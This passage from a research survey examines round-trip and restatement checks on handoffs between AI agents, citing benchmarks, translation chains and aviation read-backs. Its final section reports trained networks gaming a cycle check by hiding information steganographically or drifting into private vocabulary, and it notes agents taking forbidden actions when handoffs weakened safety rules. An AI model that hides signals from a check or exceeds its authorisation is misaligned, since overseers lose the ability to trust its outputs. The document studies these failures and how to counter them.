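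One likely reason for the slower loss is that some documents are much easier than others. A model that keeps 94% of every document in each round trip has 54% left after ten. A model that keeps all of half the documents and 88% of the other half also averages 94% in the first round trip, but has an average of 64% left after ten. The failure figures fit this explanation. If every round trip had carried the same 13.9% risk, 78% of GPT-5.4's runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth, compared with the actual 55.2%.

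A chain test that repeats one edit would make a model look safer than it is. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues applied a single pair of instructions ten times in a row and compared the result with the usual mixture of edits. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 when it repeated one pair and 66.9 when the edits varied. A model that has already split and merged a ledger in one way tends to do little further harm by repeating the process, but a new kind of edit can cause new kinds of error.

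### Document size, distractors and tools

Several conditions that barely matter in one round trip matter a great deal after ten. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| Main test, with distractors | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Main test, without distractors | 94.7 | 77.8 |
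| Main test, with distractors and tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |

The size comparison covers five fields and has no distractors, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the main test. In this comparison, the gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7 points to more than 31. The effect of the distractors grew from less than half a point to about 6. An operator testing a pipeline on short, tidy examples would underestimate both effects.

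Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower than they had without tools, by an average of about 6 points. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could complete alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. A short program can move ledger entries between files without retyping them, but the models often wrote out the new files themselves instead of editing them with code. Using tools also at least doubled the amount of input text the models processed. The tool setup was basic, so the result is weak evidence about systems built for a particular kind of document.

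The kind of damage changed as models improved. In the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, 70% to 73% of the loss came from missing content. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 22% to 27% did, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. Counting the entries in a ledger would catch much of the missing content but almost none of the errors in the entries that remain.

### Whether the models attempted the edits

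Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each step attempted the edit, and it classified nearly all of them as attempts. It did not have to judge whether the edits were correct, which is harder.

The sample covered five bands of scores, from near-total loss to near-perfect recovery, to show whether low scores came from models that had not tried. Models had mostly tried even in the band below 20, where the judge classed 82.3% of steps as full or partial attempts. Another 8% of steps in that band were impossible because earlier errors had removed the content the instruction referred to. In the near-perfect band, 9.5% of steps were only partial attempts, so some of the highest scores went to models that made an easier edit than the one requested.

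### Why the score cannot locate the error

If the final ledger is missing an entry, the model may have left it out of every category file during the split or skipped it during the merge. Both errors produce the same final ledger, and Laban and colleagues compare documents only after complete round trips, so they cannot tell which step caused a loss.

An operator could often find out by keeping the category files and checking them for the missing entry. But that requires a different test for every kind of edit, and the main appeal of a round trip is that it avoids such tests.

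Some errors don't appear in the final ledger. If the model files a train ticket under food, merging the files by date puts the ticket back where it was, and the round trip scores 100. Anyone who used the food file before the merge would still have had the wrong total. Laban and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as a measure of how well content survives editing, and they warn that a high score does not guarantee a good forward edit.

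### Generic comparators on long documents

The scores above come from purpose-built programs, one for each field. Most operators would prefer a comparator that works on any document, so Laban and colleagues compared eight generic ones with their field-specific scores on 9,851 pairs of original and returned documents. The generic comparators included measures of shared text, measures of closeness in meaning and two models used as judges.

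About half the pairs were easy because the returned document was much shorter or longer than the original. On the rest, where the lengths differed by at most about 20%, the best comparator was GPT-5.4, which rated each pair from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.474 with the purpose-built scores, explaining about 22% of their variation. It cost more than $4 per 1,000 comparisons, while simple measures of shared text reached correlations of about 0.4 at almost no cost. BERTScore did worst, at 0.284, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens of a document.

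The comparators also erred in different directions. Measures of shared text tended to penalize harmless changes, which would cause false alarms in a live check. GPT-5.4 and the measures of closeness in meaning tended to give damaged documents high scores because the text still looked much like the original, so a live check using them would miss faults.

The claimcheck comparator did much better, but it read one short specification at a time and had a list of differences to look for. GPT-5.4 had to give a single score to a document of several thousand tokens. Comparing long documents section by section might give better results, but this experiment did not include that method.

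### Microsoft's clarification and newer models

The paper by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research drew enough attention that the company published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of a model's overall capability, its success at tasks or the results for users. It adds that the basic tool setup does not represent production systems, which often include verification steps, specialised software and human review.

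This is a fair limit on the findings, since nobody checked or corrected anything between the 20 edits. The clarification keeps the original results, with losses of 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It gives no figures for how much the safeguards in production systems reduce the loss, so an operator who relies on them would still have to measure their effect.

The scores may also be out of date because models are improving. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, dates from March 2026. It scored 71.5 after 20 edits, while a version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier scored 14.7. Later models probably lose less. If they improve as earlier ones did, their critical failures will become rarer, and a short test will be less likely to include one.

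### A hundred translations of a news story

Many handoffs have no exact inverse, so other researchers have used chains of translations or retellings. In 2024, Perez and colleagues had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from texts in long chains. They tracked how toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length changed, but did not measure whether the facts were preserved.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, instructing them to preserve all the original meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then broke each returned text into individual claims and checked them against the original.

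Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated one story into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after stone slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the story was nearly intact, although the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. After 100, a small car was receiving the compensation.

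The names of things and the connections between facts became inaccurate before the topic changed. The number 50,000 survived all 100 round trips, but it went from being the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A comparator that checked only for the number would have passed every version that kept it, even though the currency had changed by the tenth round trip.

Llama's average rate of factual loss on news stories was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this was because the models had seen less Thai in training. Chains that mixed models and passed through both French and Thai did even worse. Their factual score, which can range from 0 to 1, fell to about 0.06 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so almost all the loss occurred in the first ten rounds.

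A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, slowed the loss, and so did a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature close to zero, the French chains lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

That stability arises because a model with no randomness always gives the same output for the same input. Once a text comes back from a round trip unchanged, it will come back unchanged every time, even if an earlier round introduced an error. A cycle check that starts from this later version will miss that error.

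These models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Their results show how a chain can distort a story, but the rates of loss are a poor guide to current systems.

### Passing on the important parts

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, in English-only chains of 100 agents. Each agent received a text with the instruction to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." The first experiment started with an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They tracked 26 details in it, such as the $4.7 million budget, the 6–3 council vote and an opponent's warning that costs were likely to rise. They ran the chain 100 times.

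On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived to the end of the chain. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the messages settled at about nine details and about 50 words. Expressions of doubt and claims made by people in the story disappeared first, both with a half-life of one step. Quotations, percentages and durations lasted only slightly longer. The name of the city survived in every chain. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing, because the details were no longer in the message.

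The instruction encouraged much of this loss. An agent told to share the important parts may reasonably leave out a percentage, and the next agent cannot know it was there. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents repeatedly summarise a message, but it isn't evidence that they are unable to copy one.

For a second experiment, on confidence, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they had all moved close to 4.4. In a working pipeline, the same tendency could turn both a guess and a firm prohibition into mild advice.

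People may not notice such changes. In follow-up experiments, readers found texts from the end of a chain more credible and more polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts. A person who reviews only the last message in a pipeline therefore cannot easily tell what is missing.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human societies, tested the effect of instructing agents to be accurate. It repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words, with instructions to do so as accurately as possible. The audit removed the request for accuracy in one new version and instructed the agents to be as inaccurate as possible in another.

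Similarity in meaning was calculated from numerical representations of the messages. It fell significantly faster in chains without the request for accuracy than in chains with it. The decline without the request was not statistically distinguishable from the decline in chains told to be inaccurate, although a real difference is possible (p = 0.079). The score covers whole messages, so it does not show which details were lost first. The results suggest that a developer who wants a faithful handoff should ask for one explicitly.

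Such a request can be enough with a capable model. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed work instructions through six agents, each of which had to reissue the complete message. The instructions contained 12 facts, including names, deadlines, quantities and prohibitions. A separate call to a strong model then answered 12 questions from each message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

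When the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every message format. All of the facts survived when the agents wrote ordinary prose and were told to keep every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. Asking each agent to analyse the task before passing it on made the messages 24% to 53% longer but caused no measurable loss of facts.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, lost far more facts, and the format affected where in the chain it lost them. Prose with the instruction to be exact kept 96% of the facts at the first handoff and 82% by the sixth. A JSON form with fixed fields kept only 80% at the first but still had 75% at the sixth. Zeng suggests that the fixed fields made each fact easier to copy by giving it a definite place. In such a pipeline, a single check just after the model fills in the form would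 catch most of the losses, whereas prose would need checks further along.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In another test with the small model, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible for a task after the third handoff. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. No agent could have worked out the right name, since nothing else in the message implied it. The error had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts, but an error in a figure that other figures depend on might well spread.

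### Notes on unfinished work

Agents often have to pass on conclusions that they are still working out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, eight agents took turns playing one round each of a small game with hidden rules, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. The comparison was a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered them. There were 56 games, and each round was worth up to five points. Over the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 points as a single agent and 4.12 in a chain.

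Most of this loss came from summarising earlier summaries, so the remedy was to let each agent read the record of all earlier rounds before writing its note. In the ten games with the largest losses, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, without making the notes longer. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note, mark what it had verified or keep a list of open questions helped little.

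A cycle check between consecutive notes would have missed most of the problem. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 87% to 89% of cases for these two models. The agents failed to write down observations whose importance they had not yet recognised, and so lost them. A check can find such gaps only by comparing the note with the record of play.

### What a chain adds to a single round trip

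Chains are most useful in practice for exposing failures too rare to appear in a short test. With GPT-5.4, a critical failure would have appeared in about one run in seven after one round trip, and did appear in more than half of runs after ten. Ten separate round trips, each with a different edit and a fresh copy of the document, might expose as many failures, but only a chain can show how errors combine, for example when a lost section makes a later edit impossible.

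Checking each version in a chain only against the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If a comparator allows a loss of up to two points per step, a document that loses one point at each of 20 steps will pass every check and end up 20 points worse. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal this decline, and the step-by-step comparison would still show where a sudden drop occurred.

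The DELEGATE-52 results are fairly encouraging for detecting sudden drops. A check that flagged every drop of 10 points or more would catch 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss if its comparator were as good as the purpose-built programs. A generic comparator would probably catch less, and a live check would have to work without the known inverse instructions that make the benchmark possible.

A chain experiment with Zeng's design could properly test such a check. After the third handoff, each chain split into two copies, one with the wrong name and one without, and both continued to the sixth. An operator could run a cycle check against the original message at every later handoff in both copies. Flags in the altered copies would give the detection rate, and flags in the clean copies would give the false-alarm rate, excluding flags for facts the agents had lost on their own.

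## Read-back and back-translation in working systems

Much of the evidence on restatement comes from people, because few experiments have tested it with AI agents. Aviation has the best measurements of how well it works. A pilot repeats the controller's instruction over the radio, which is called a *read-back*, and the controller listens for mistakes and corrects them.

### Read-backs in air traffic control

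Several studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have counted errors in recorded radio traffic. In a 1994 FAA analysis of 8,444 messages from ten control towers, fewer than 1% of read-backs contained an error. Controllers missed seven of the 19 errors, or 37%. The most common mistake was confusing the left and right runways of the same number.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, found much higher rates at five busy facilities that guide aircraft to and from airports. Of 11,159 controller messages, 688 (6.2%) drew a read-back with at least one error, and controllers left 665 of the 723 errors uncorrected. These figures count abbreviations as errors, such as "one four" for a heading of one four zero. Under a looser standard that accepted such abbreviations, the error rate was 1.3%.

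The type of error made a large difference to whether the controller corrected it.

| Error in the read-back | Number | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 461 | 1.7% |
| Something replaced | 243 | 18.9% |
| – of which a wrong number | 128 | 29.7% |
| Items in the wrong order | 19 | 21.1% |

Controllers ignored nearly all the omissions, many of which were harmless, but they also let 90 of the 128 wrong numbers pass. The recordings came from periods of heavy traffic, when controllers had little time to listen. Some may have noticed an error and watched the aircraft on radar instead of correcting it, but the recordings could not show this.

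The share of faulty read-backs rose with message length, from 3.8% for messages covering one topic, such as altitude or speed, to 25.7% for messages covering four. This increase appeared for aircraft approaching an airport but not for those departing. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), a later study of traffic between airports, found that 4.0% of pilots' responses contained a wrong or reordered item, and that these errors also rose with the number of topics. It recommended at most three topics per message and a separate message for any change of route.

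Very few of these errors lead to an incident. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated that one uncorrected read-back error in about 163,000 contributes to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission. The estimate combines incident records with a rough figure of one read-back error per hour on each radio frequency. The risk is low partly because a pilot may misspeak and still follow the instruction correctly.

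While designing software to catch the errors that controllers miss, Chen and colleagues found that most differences between an instruction and its read-back need no correction. At John F. Kennedy airport in New York, for example, a controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway and stop before another. The pilot repeated the instructions in a different order and left out the right turn. The controller said nothing, probably because a right turn was the only sensible way to reach the runway they had both named. A program that required matching words would have raised a false alarm. Retired controllers who advised on the design also liked the idea of delaying each alarm so that the controller could correct the pilot first.

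A read-back also gives the speaker a chance to catch their own mistake. A 1998 FAA study of incident reports treats failing to catch it as a separate category of error. If a controller means runway 22 left but says "22 right", and the pilot repeats "22 right", the read-back matches what the controller said. The controller will notice the error only by comparing the read-back with what they meant to say. Likewise, when the planning agent types 50,000 instead of 5,000, a program can catch the error only by comparing the restatement with the instructions the planning agent received.

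### Explaining in one's own words

Medicine uses both literal repetition and more demanding restatement. In *closed-loop communication*, a doctor orders a dose, a nurse repeats it, and the doctor confirms that the nurse heard correctly. In *teach-back*, a clinician asks a patient to explain in their own words how they will take a medicine. A patient can repeat "two tablets twice a day" without realising that this means four tablets daily. Asking how many tablets they will need for a week would expose the misunderstanding.

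Questionnaire translators use a stricter procedure. In Brislin's method, reviewers compare the original questions with a blind back-translation. If they find a difference in meaning, the translators revise the text and repeat the process. Brislin also compared people's responses to the original and translated versions. Those responses do not depend on the back-translator, who may hide errors in a poor translation by correcting them.

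The main alternative to back-translation is the human equivalent of a direct judge: a committee of bilingual experts who read the translation beside the original and discuss any problems. They can see awkward or overly formal wording that a skilled back-translator would smooth over, which is part of Coulthard's case for relying on expert translators. However, back-translation lets someone who reads only the original language take part in the check, which is also its main attraction for companies that translate into dozens of languages.

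### Structured handoffs between agents

Developers of AI pipelines have mostly tried to prevent misunderstandings by controlling the format of messages. Barrak's planner, executor and critic pipeline is one of the few with published results. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles on 673 multiple-choice questions. In the simple version of the pipeline, each agent passed its current answer to the next. In the structured version, the system validated each answer and passed it on in a consistent format, with a record of what each agent had done.

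| Agents | Questions | Simple pipeline | Structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o | School and entrance exams | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| Three Claude Sonnet | Programming | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Three Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programming | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Three GPT-4o | Logic | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Three Gemini 2.5 Pro | Logic | 81.3% | 85.2% |

Across all eight combinations and three question sets, accuracy rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The large gains came in pipelines that included a weaker model. Gemini alone scored within about one percentage point of the best structured pipeline on every set, so the structure mostly recovered accuracy that a poor pipeline had lost.

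It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the format, because the critic in the structured version saw both earlier answers, while each agent in the simple version saw only the latest one. Seeing two different answers gives a critic a reason to look more closely, whatever their format.

No agent in this study restated what it had been asked to do. The system checked whether an answer had the right format and, for the analysis, whether it matched the answer key. An operator with a live pipeline has no answer key, so a wrong answer in the right format passes validation. The planner's mistakes were the hardest to recover from. On the exam questions, GPT-4o introduced an error as planner in 40.5% of cases, compared with 7.4% for Gemini. Choosing a better planner might therefore help more than adding checks after it.

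A fixed format can still expose a misunderstanding by showing that something is missing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent to arrange a trip. The booking agent might assume that the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office. But if the booking form has fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the agent can see that they are empty and ask for the missing information. The same framework recommends *interpretation logging*, which means recording both each message and what the agent inferred from it. Such a log contains much of what a restatement would, but it prevents an error only if someone compares it with the sender's intention before the agent acts.

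### Checks while the agents are working

Another approach compares the work of several models as they produce it. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song et al., 2025) addresses pipelines that split a large task into smaller ones and assume that each result is reliable. Its system, SeqCV, runs the smaller tasks one after another and gives each agent all the results that have already passed a check. It stops after every short stretch of text and accepts that stretch only if different models consistently support it. Otherwise, it discards the text and splits the task into smaller parts.

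Yao and colleagues report that SeqCV improved accuracy by up to 30% over existing agent systems on several reasoning and coordination tasks, though the typical gain may be much smaller. Like an early handoff check, the design catches an error before later agents build on it, and it avoids correcting the same misunderstanding repeatedly in different parts of the project.

SeqCV tests whether models agree on the content of an answer, while a restatement tests whether the receiver has understood the sender. The two checks can give different results when an instruction is ambiguous. If every model misreads "next Friday" in the same way, SeqCV will accept the wrong date, but a restatement that gave the date in full would let the manager see the mistake.

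The kinds of error found at handoffs suggest how far restatement could help. *AgentAsk* sorted 824 handoff errors into four groups: corrupted intermediate results (36.8%), missing information (29.1%), ambiguous references (27.3%), and tasks given to an unsuitable agent (6.8%). Restatement is best suited to ambiguous references, because the receiver has to say which file or customer it thinks the sender means. It could expose missing information if the sender notices the gap. It does little against corrupted results, because the receiver will usually repeat them unchanged.

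### Asking the receiver what the task is

It is hard to find published experiments in which an agent restates its instructions in its own words before acting, and the most relevant recent study used multiple choice instead. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) gave 6,629 questions to five open-weight models and asked each model to identify the kind of task from a set of options: the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "none of these" or unclear. For example, the intended task for "Who designed this building?" is to name a person, so a model that took it as a request for a profession would have misunderstood it.

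The error rate ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano. Some of this gap came from the test itself, because most of Nemotron's excess errors involved the last option in the list. When the correct description was first or second, the worst model made 3.8 times as many errors as the best, compared with about six times overall. Free restatement would avoid this problem but would need a comparator to check whether the restatement was right.

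Yang and colleagues had the models answer the questions in separate sessions and found that understanding the task was a poor predictor of answering correctly. On five of the six question collections, error rates differed by at most five percentage points between cases where the model had identified the task and cases where it had not. When a model chose the wrong task, it still answered correctly about a third of the time. The questions were mostly factual, and a model can easily understand a factual question without knowing the answer. In a pipeline, a perfect restatement would likewise be weak evidence that the agent can do the work.

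The study also tested whether rewriting messages could prevent misunderstandings. On 1,579 questions, a rewriting system lowered the error rate on the comprehension check from 4.16% to 2.31%. In 97% of the messages it changed, it kept the original question and added a line stating what the answer should contain. The rewrites helped all five receivers, and telling the system exactly which model would receive the message made almost no further difference. The share of wrong answers fell by only one percentage point, from 59.3% to 58.3%.

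When a handoff contains rules, asking the receiver what it is allowed to do may be more useful than asking it to repeat the message. Sun and colleagues gave the same 64 handoffs, most of them with weakened safety requirements, to agents that had to choose an action. The agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to 1.6% when they were prompted to check whether the action had visible authorisation, although the handoffs were just as damaged. Read-back could have missed the problem, because an agent could accurately repeat that the approval was a formality. But the result depends on including the right check in the prompt, and a developer cannot list every requirement that a handoff might weaken.

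### Passing on uncertainty in words

Agents often describe a probability with a word such as "likely", which the next agent has to interpret. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models by giving each one a probability between 0 and 100 and asking for the word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they gave the same model its own answer and asked for a number. Each model made 150 of these round trips, and its score is the average difference between the first number and the last.

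An average error above 25 points is worse than ignoring the input, since a model that always returned 50 would do that well. Some error is unavoidable because models use few distinct values. If a model returns only k different numbers, each must stand for a range about 100/k points wide. The average distance from the middle of such a range is a quarter of its width, so the average error cannot be expected to fall below 25/k.

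| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest expected error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

More than half of GPT-5.4's error came from its small range of values, while most of the weaker models' error came from inconsistency between the two directions. Four of the 19 models did worse than always returning 50, and one of them, Mistral 7B, was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Small models generally did worst, which matters because developers often use them for the cheaper steps in a pipeline.

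The same model did both steps, so the test does not measure what happens when one model writes "likely" and a different model reads it. The loss could be greater if the two models use the word differently. Even a perfect score would not show that a person would understand the word in the same way. In another part of the study, the models gave "possible" an average probability of about 51%, compared with about 37% in earlier surveys of people. A model could turn 50% into "possible" and back into 50%, while a manager reading the report took the word to mean closer to one in three.

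This is a mild case of the relabelling problem, and it is easy to fix when the sender already has a number. If a fraud-checking agent estimates a 30% chance that an invoice is false, it can pass on "30%" along with any description in words. Operators can then use the round trip to test models before building a pipeline, instead of running it on every message.

### A commercial back-translation check

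Lingo.dev, which sells automated translation, offers back-translation as an optional stage. Its co-founder and chief executive describes the design in the product documentation (Prilutskiy, *Back-translation check*). The system translates a text, rewords the translation if the customer has asked for that, and then translates the result back into the original language. An AI model compares the back-translation with the original and grades any difference as minor, major or critical.

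The system counts a synonym or a reordered clause as a minor difference, which it records without changing the translation. A dropped qualification is major, and a changed number or a reversed negation is critical. For major and critical differences, another AI step corrects the translation. The documentation recommends the check for high-stakes text such as contracts and dosage instructions, especially in languages that nobody on the customer's team can read.

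Some of these choices follow good practice. The check runs on the final wording, so it can catch errors introduced by the rewording. The grades keep harmless differences from triggering a correction, much as controllers accept a read-back that gives the items in a different order. The documentation describes how a company built such a check, but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't establish how well the check works.

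The design could hide errors because the return step uses the same configuration as the forward step, including the customer's glossary, adapted for the reverse direction. If the glossary pairs an English legal term with the wrong German one, the system may translate the term incorrectly into German and then restore the correct English term in the return step. A return step without the glossary would be more likely to expose the mistake, but it would also raise more false alarms over the customer's preferred vocabulary.

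The second weakness is that the system, as Prilutskiy describes it, does not back-translate the corrected text, so readers may get a version that the check has never tested. A customer could either follow Brislin and check the corrected text again, or have a person review every text with a critical difference.

### What carries over from people to agents

Literal read-back is less useful between agents than between people. A pilot may mishear a number over a noisy radio or forget part of a long message, and reading the message back exposes both problems. A written message between agents normally arrives intact, and a capable model can copy all of it without understanding it. Agents therefore need something closer to teach-back. In the payment example, an operator could ask the payment agent what it would do with an invoice for 6,000 euros. An agent that understood the 5,000-euro limit would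 say that it needed a manager's approval, while one that read the limit as 50,000 would say that it could pay.

The advice to keep messages short probably applies to models too, even though they do not share the limits of human memory. Laban and colleagues found that models damaged long documents more than short ones, and a comparator can also miss more in a long restatement. Automated checks have an advantage with fixed items such as amounts and dates, because a program can compare every number in every message, while a busy controller may miss a wrong one.

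The independence of speaker and listener carries over least well to AI pipelines. A controller and a pilot have different training and see different instruments, and the pilot has a strong personal reason to question an instruction that seems dangerous. Two agents may be copies of one model working from the same notes, so the sender may share the receiver's misreading and fail to detect the error in the restatement.

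Using a different model for the receiver reduces this risk, but the receiver still has to restate the message itself. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models differ considerably in how often they misunderstand the same messages, so a third model's restatement is weak evidence of what the receiver understood. The independent check has to come from the person or program that compares the restatement with the original instruction. For a payment limit, a program that reads the figure directly from the company's policy could make the comparison, as could the manager who wrote the policy.

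## Cases where both ends of the loop learn together

Most of the experiments so far tested fixed models, whose behaviour did not depend on the result of the check. If a developer trains agents to pass the check, training strengthens whatever makes the returned content match the original, and a faithful forward step is only one way to get a match. For example, a model that left every document unchanged would get a perfect score on DELEGATE-52. The results of such training are the closest evidence on misaligned agents, because they include outputs that pass the check but defeat its purpose.

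### A photograph inside a map

The clearest early case comes from CycleGAN, an image-translation method from Zhu and colleagues. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, another turned maps into photographs, and both received the same penalty for any difference between the original image and the one that came back after a round trip.

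The rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, including details that no street map shows. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. The first network had learned to add a signal to the map, too faint to see, that encoded what the photograph looked like, and the second network used it to rebuild the photograph. Hiding one message inside another is called *steganography*.

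Chu and colleagues located the hidden signal by adding noise to the maps. Random changes of about three brightness levels out of 256 altered the rebuilt photographs almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Noise that varied more smoothly had little effect, so most of the information lay in the fine detail rather than in the visible map.

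The second network never saw the original photograph, but withholding the original is no protection if the first network's output contains a hidden copy. The second network also became better at reading the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues could make it produce almost any photograph they chose by adding an invisible pattern to an unrelated map, and the pattern they needed grew fainter as training went on.

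A map is supposed to leave out detail, so rewarding a system for rebuilding the original from the map creates pressure to hide the missing detail in it. A summary is also supposed to leave out detail, so rewarding two agents for rebuilding full reports from short summaries might lead them to hide information in a code based on punctuation or choice of words.

### Attempts to remove the hidden signal

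Chu and colleagues suggested giving the network a separate place for the extra information, such as a fourth channel alongside the map's three colour channels. The network would then have less need to hide information in the visible image. For a summary, the equivalent would be a labelled attachment with the omitted details.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tested two other remedies. One added random noise to each translated image before the return step. The other trained an additional network to tell the original image from the rebuilt one, given both in random order, while training the translating networks to make this difficult.

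They tried both on scenes from a video game, which the forward step had to turn into colour-coded maps of roads, cars, buildings and trees. The standard method coloured one car partly as a building and partly as a tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly, so a cycle check would have passed the translation even though it was plainly wrong.

Bashkirova and colleagues measured how much the return step relied on hidden information. They replaced every colour in the map with the nearest one from the official palette, which removed faint variations but kept the visible content. They then rebuilt the scene from the cleaned map and recorded how much the error increased. A small increase means the return step had relied mostly on the visible content.

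| Training method | Increase in error, game scenes | Increase in error, aerial photographs | Accuracy of the game maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% |
| With the guessing network | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% |

Both remedies reduced the hidden signal without removing it. The guessing network, for instance, still let through some information about road markings. The remedies made the maps only slightly more accurate, whereas training a network on correctly matched pairs of scenes and maps improved accuracy much more, to 40.4%.

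The signal also appeared when the networks turned videos of one computer-generated actor into videos of another making the same movements. That task has a natural one-to-one solution, so limiting a check to reversible tasks may not prevent hidden signals.

The palette test has a fairly direct counterpart in a pipeline. Before the return step, a program could reduce a payment order to the fields the bank uses, discarding the rest, such as comments and spacing. The rebuilt instruction would then depend only on content that affects the payment.

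### English that two agents share

Text can drift in a similar way without containing a separate hidden message. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French image captions into English and another to translate that English into German. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. The chain ended with a known German answer rather than looping back to the French, but the English could drift for a similar reason, since only the second agent had to understand it.

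The table shows BLEU scores against human translations. The ranges cover language models trained on different collections of text.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the captions | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

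Training both agents raised the German score by eight points and lowered the English score by 15. Training only the second agent achieved about three-quarters of the German improvement without changing the English.

In one run, the first agent began to write "punk" instead of "child". It did this in 15 of the 35 test captions whose correct English contained "child", and the second agent could translate "punk" into the German word for child. Nothing in the training data linked the two words. Ordinary training had produced the relabelling problem from the theory of closed loops. A check at the end of the chain would have missed it because the German was correct.

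Rewarding fluency improved the grammar more than the meaning. On a separate set of texts, the first agent's accuracy on words such as "the" and "a" rose from 57% to 72%, but its accuracy rose only from 38% to 39% on nouns and from 17% to 18% on verbs. A message can therefore become much more readable without becoming much more accurate. When Lee and colleagues also rewarded English that matched the picture, accuracy rose to 43% on nouns and 26% on verbs, because the picture connected the words to something outside the two agents.

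### Separating the check from the training

The two cases suggest that a return model should not learn alongside the agent it checks. A translator that was not part of Lee and colleagues' training would probably have read "punk" as "punk", and the mismatch would have exposed the error. An outside image network would also not have been trained to recognise the faint patterns in Chu and colleagues' maps.

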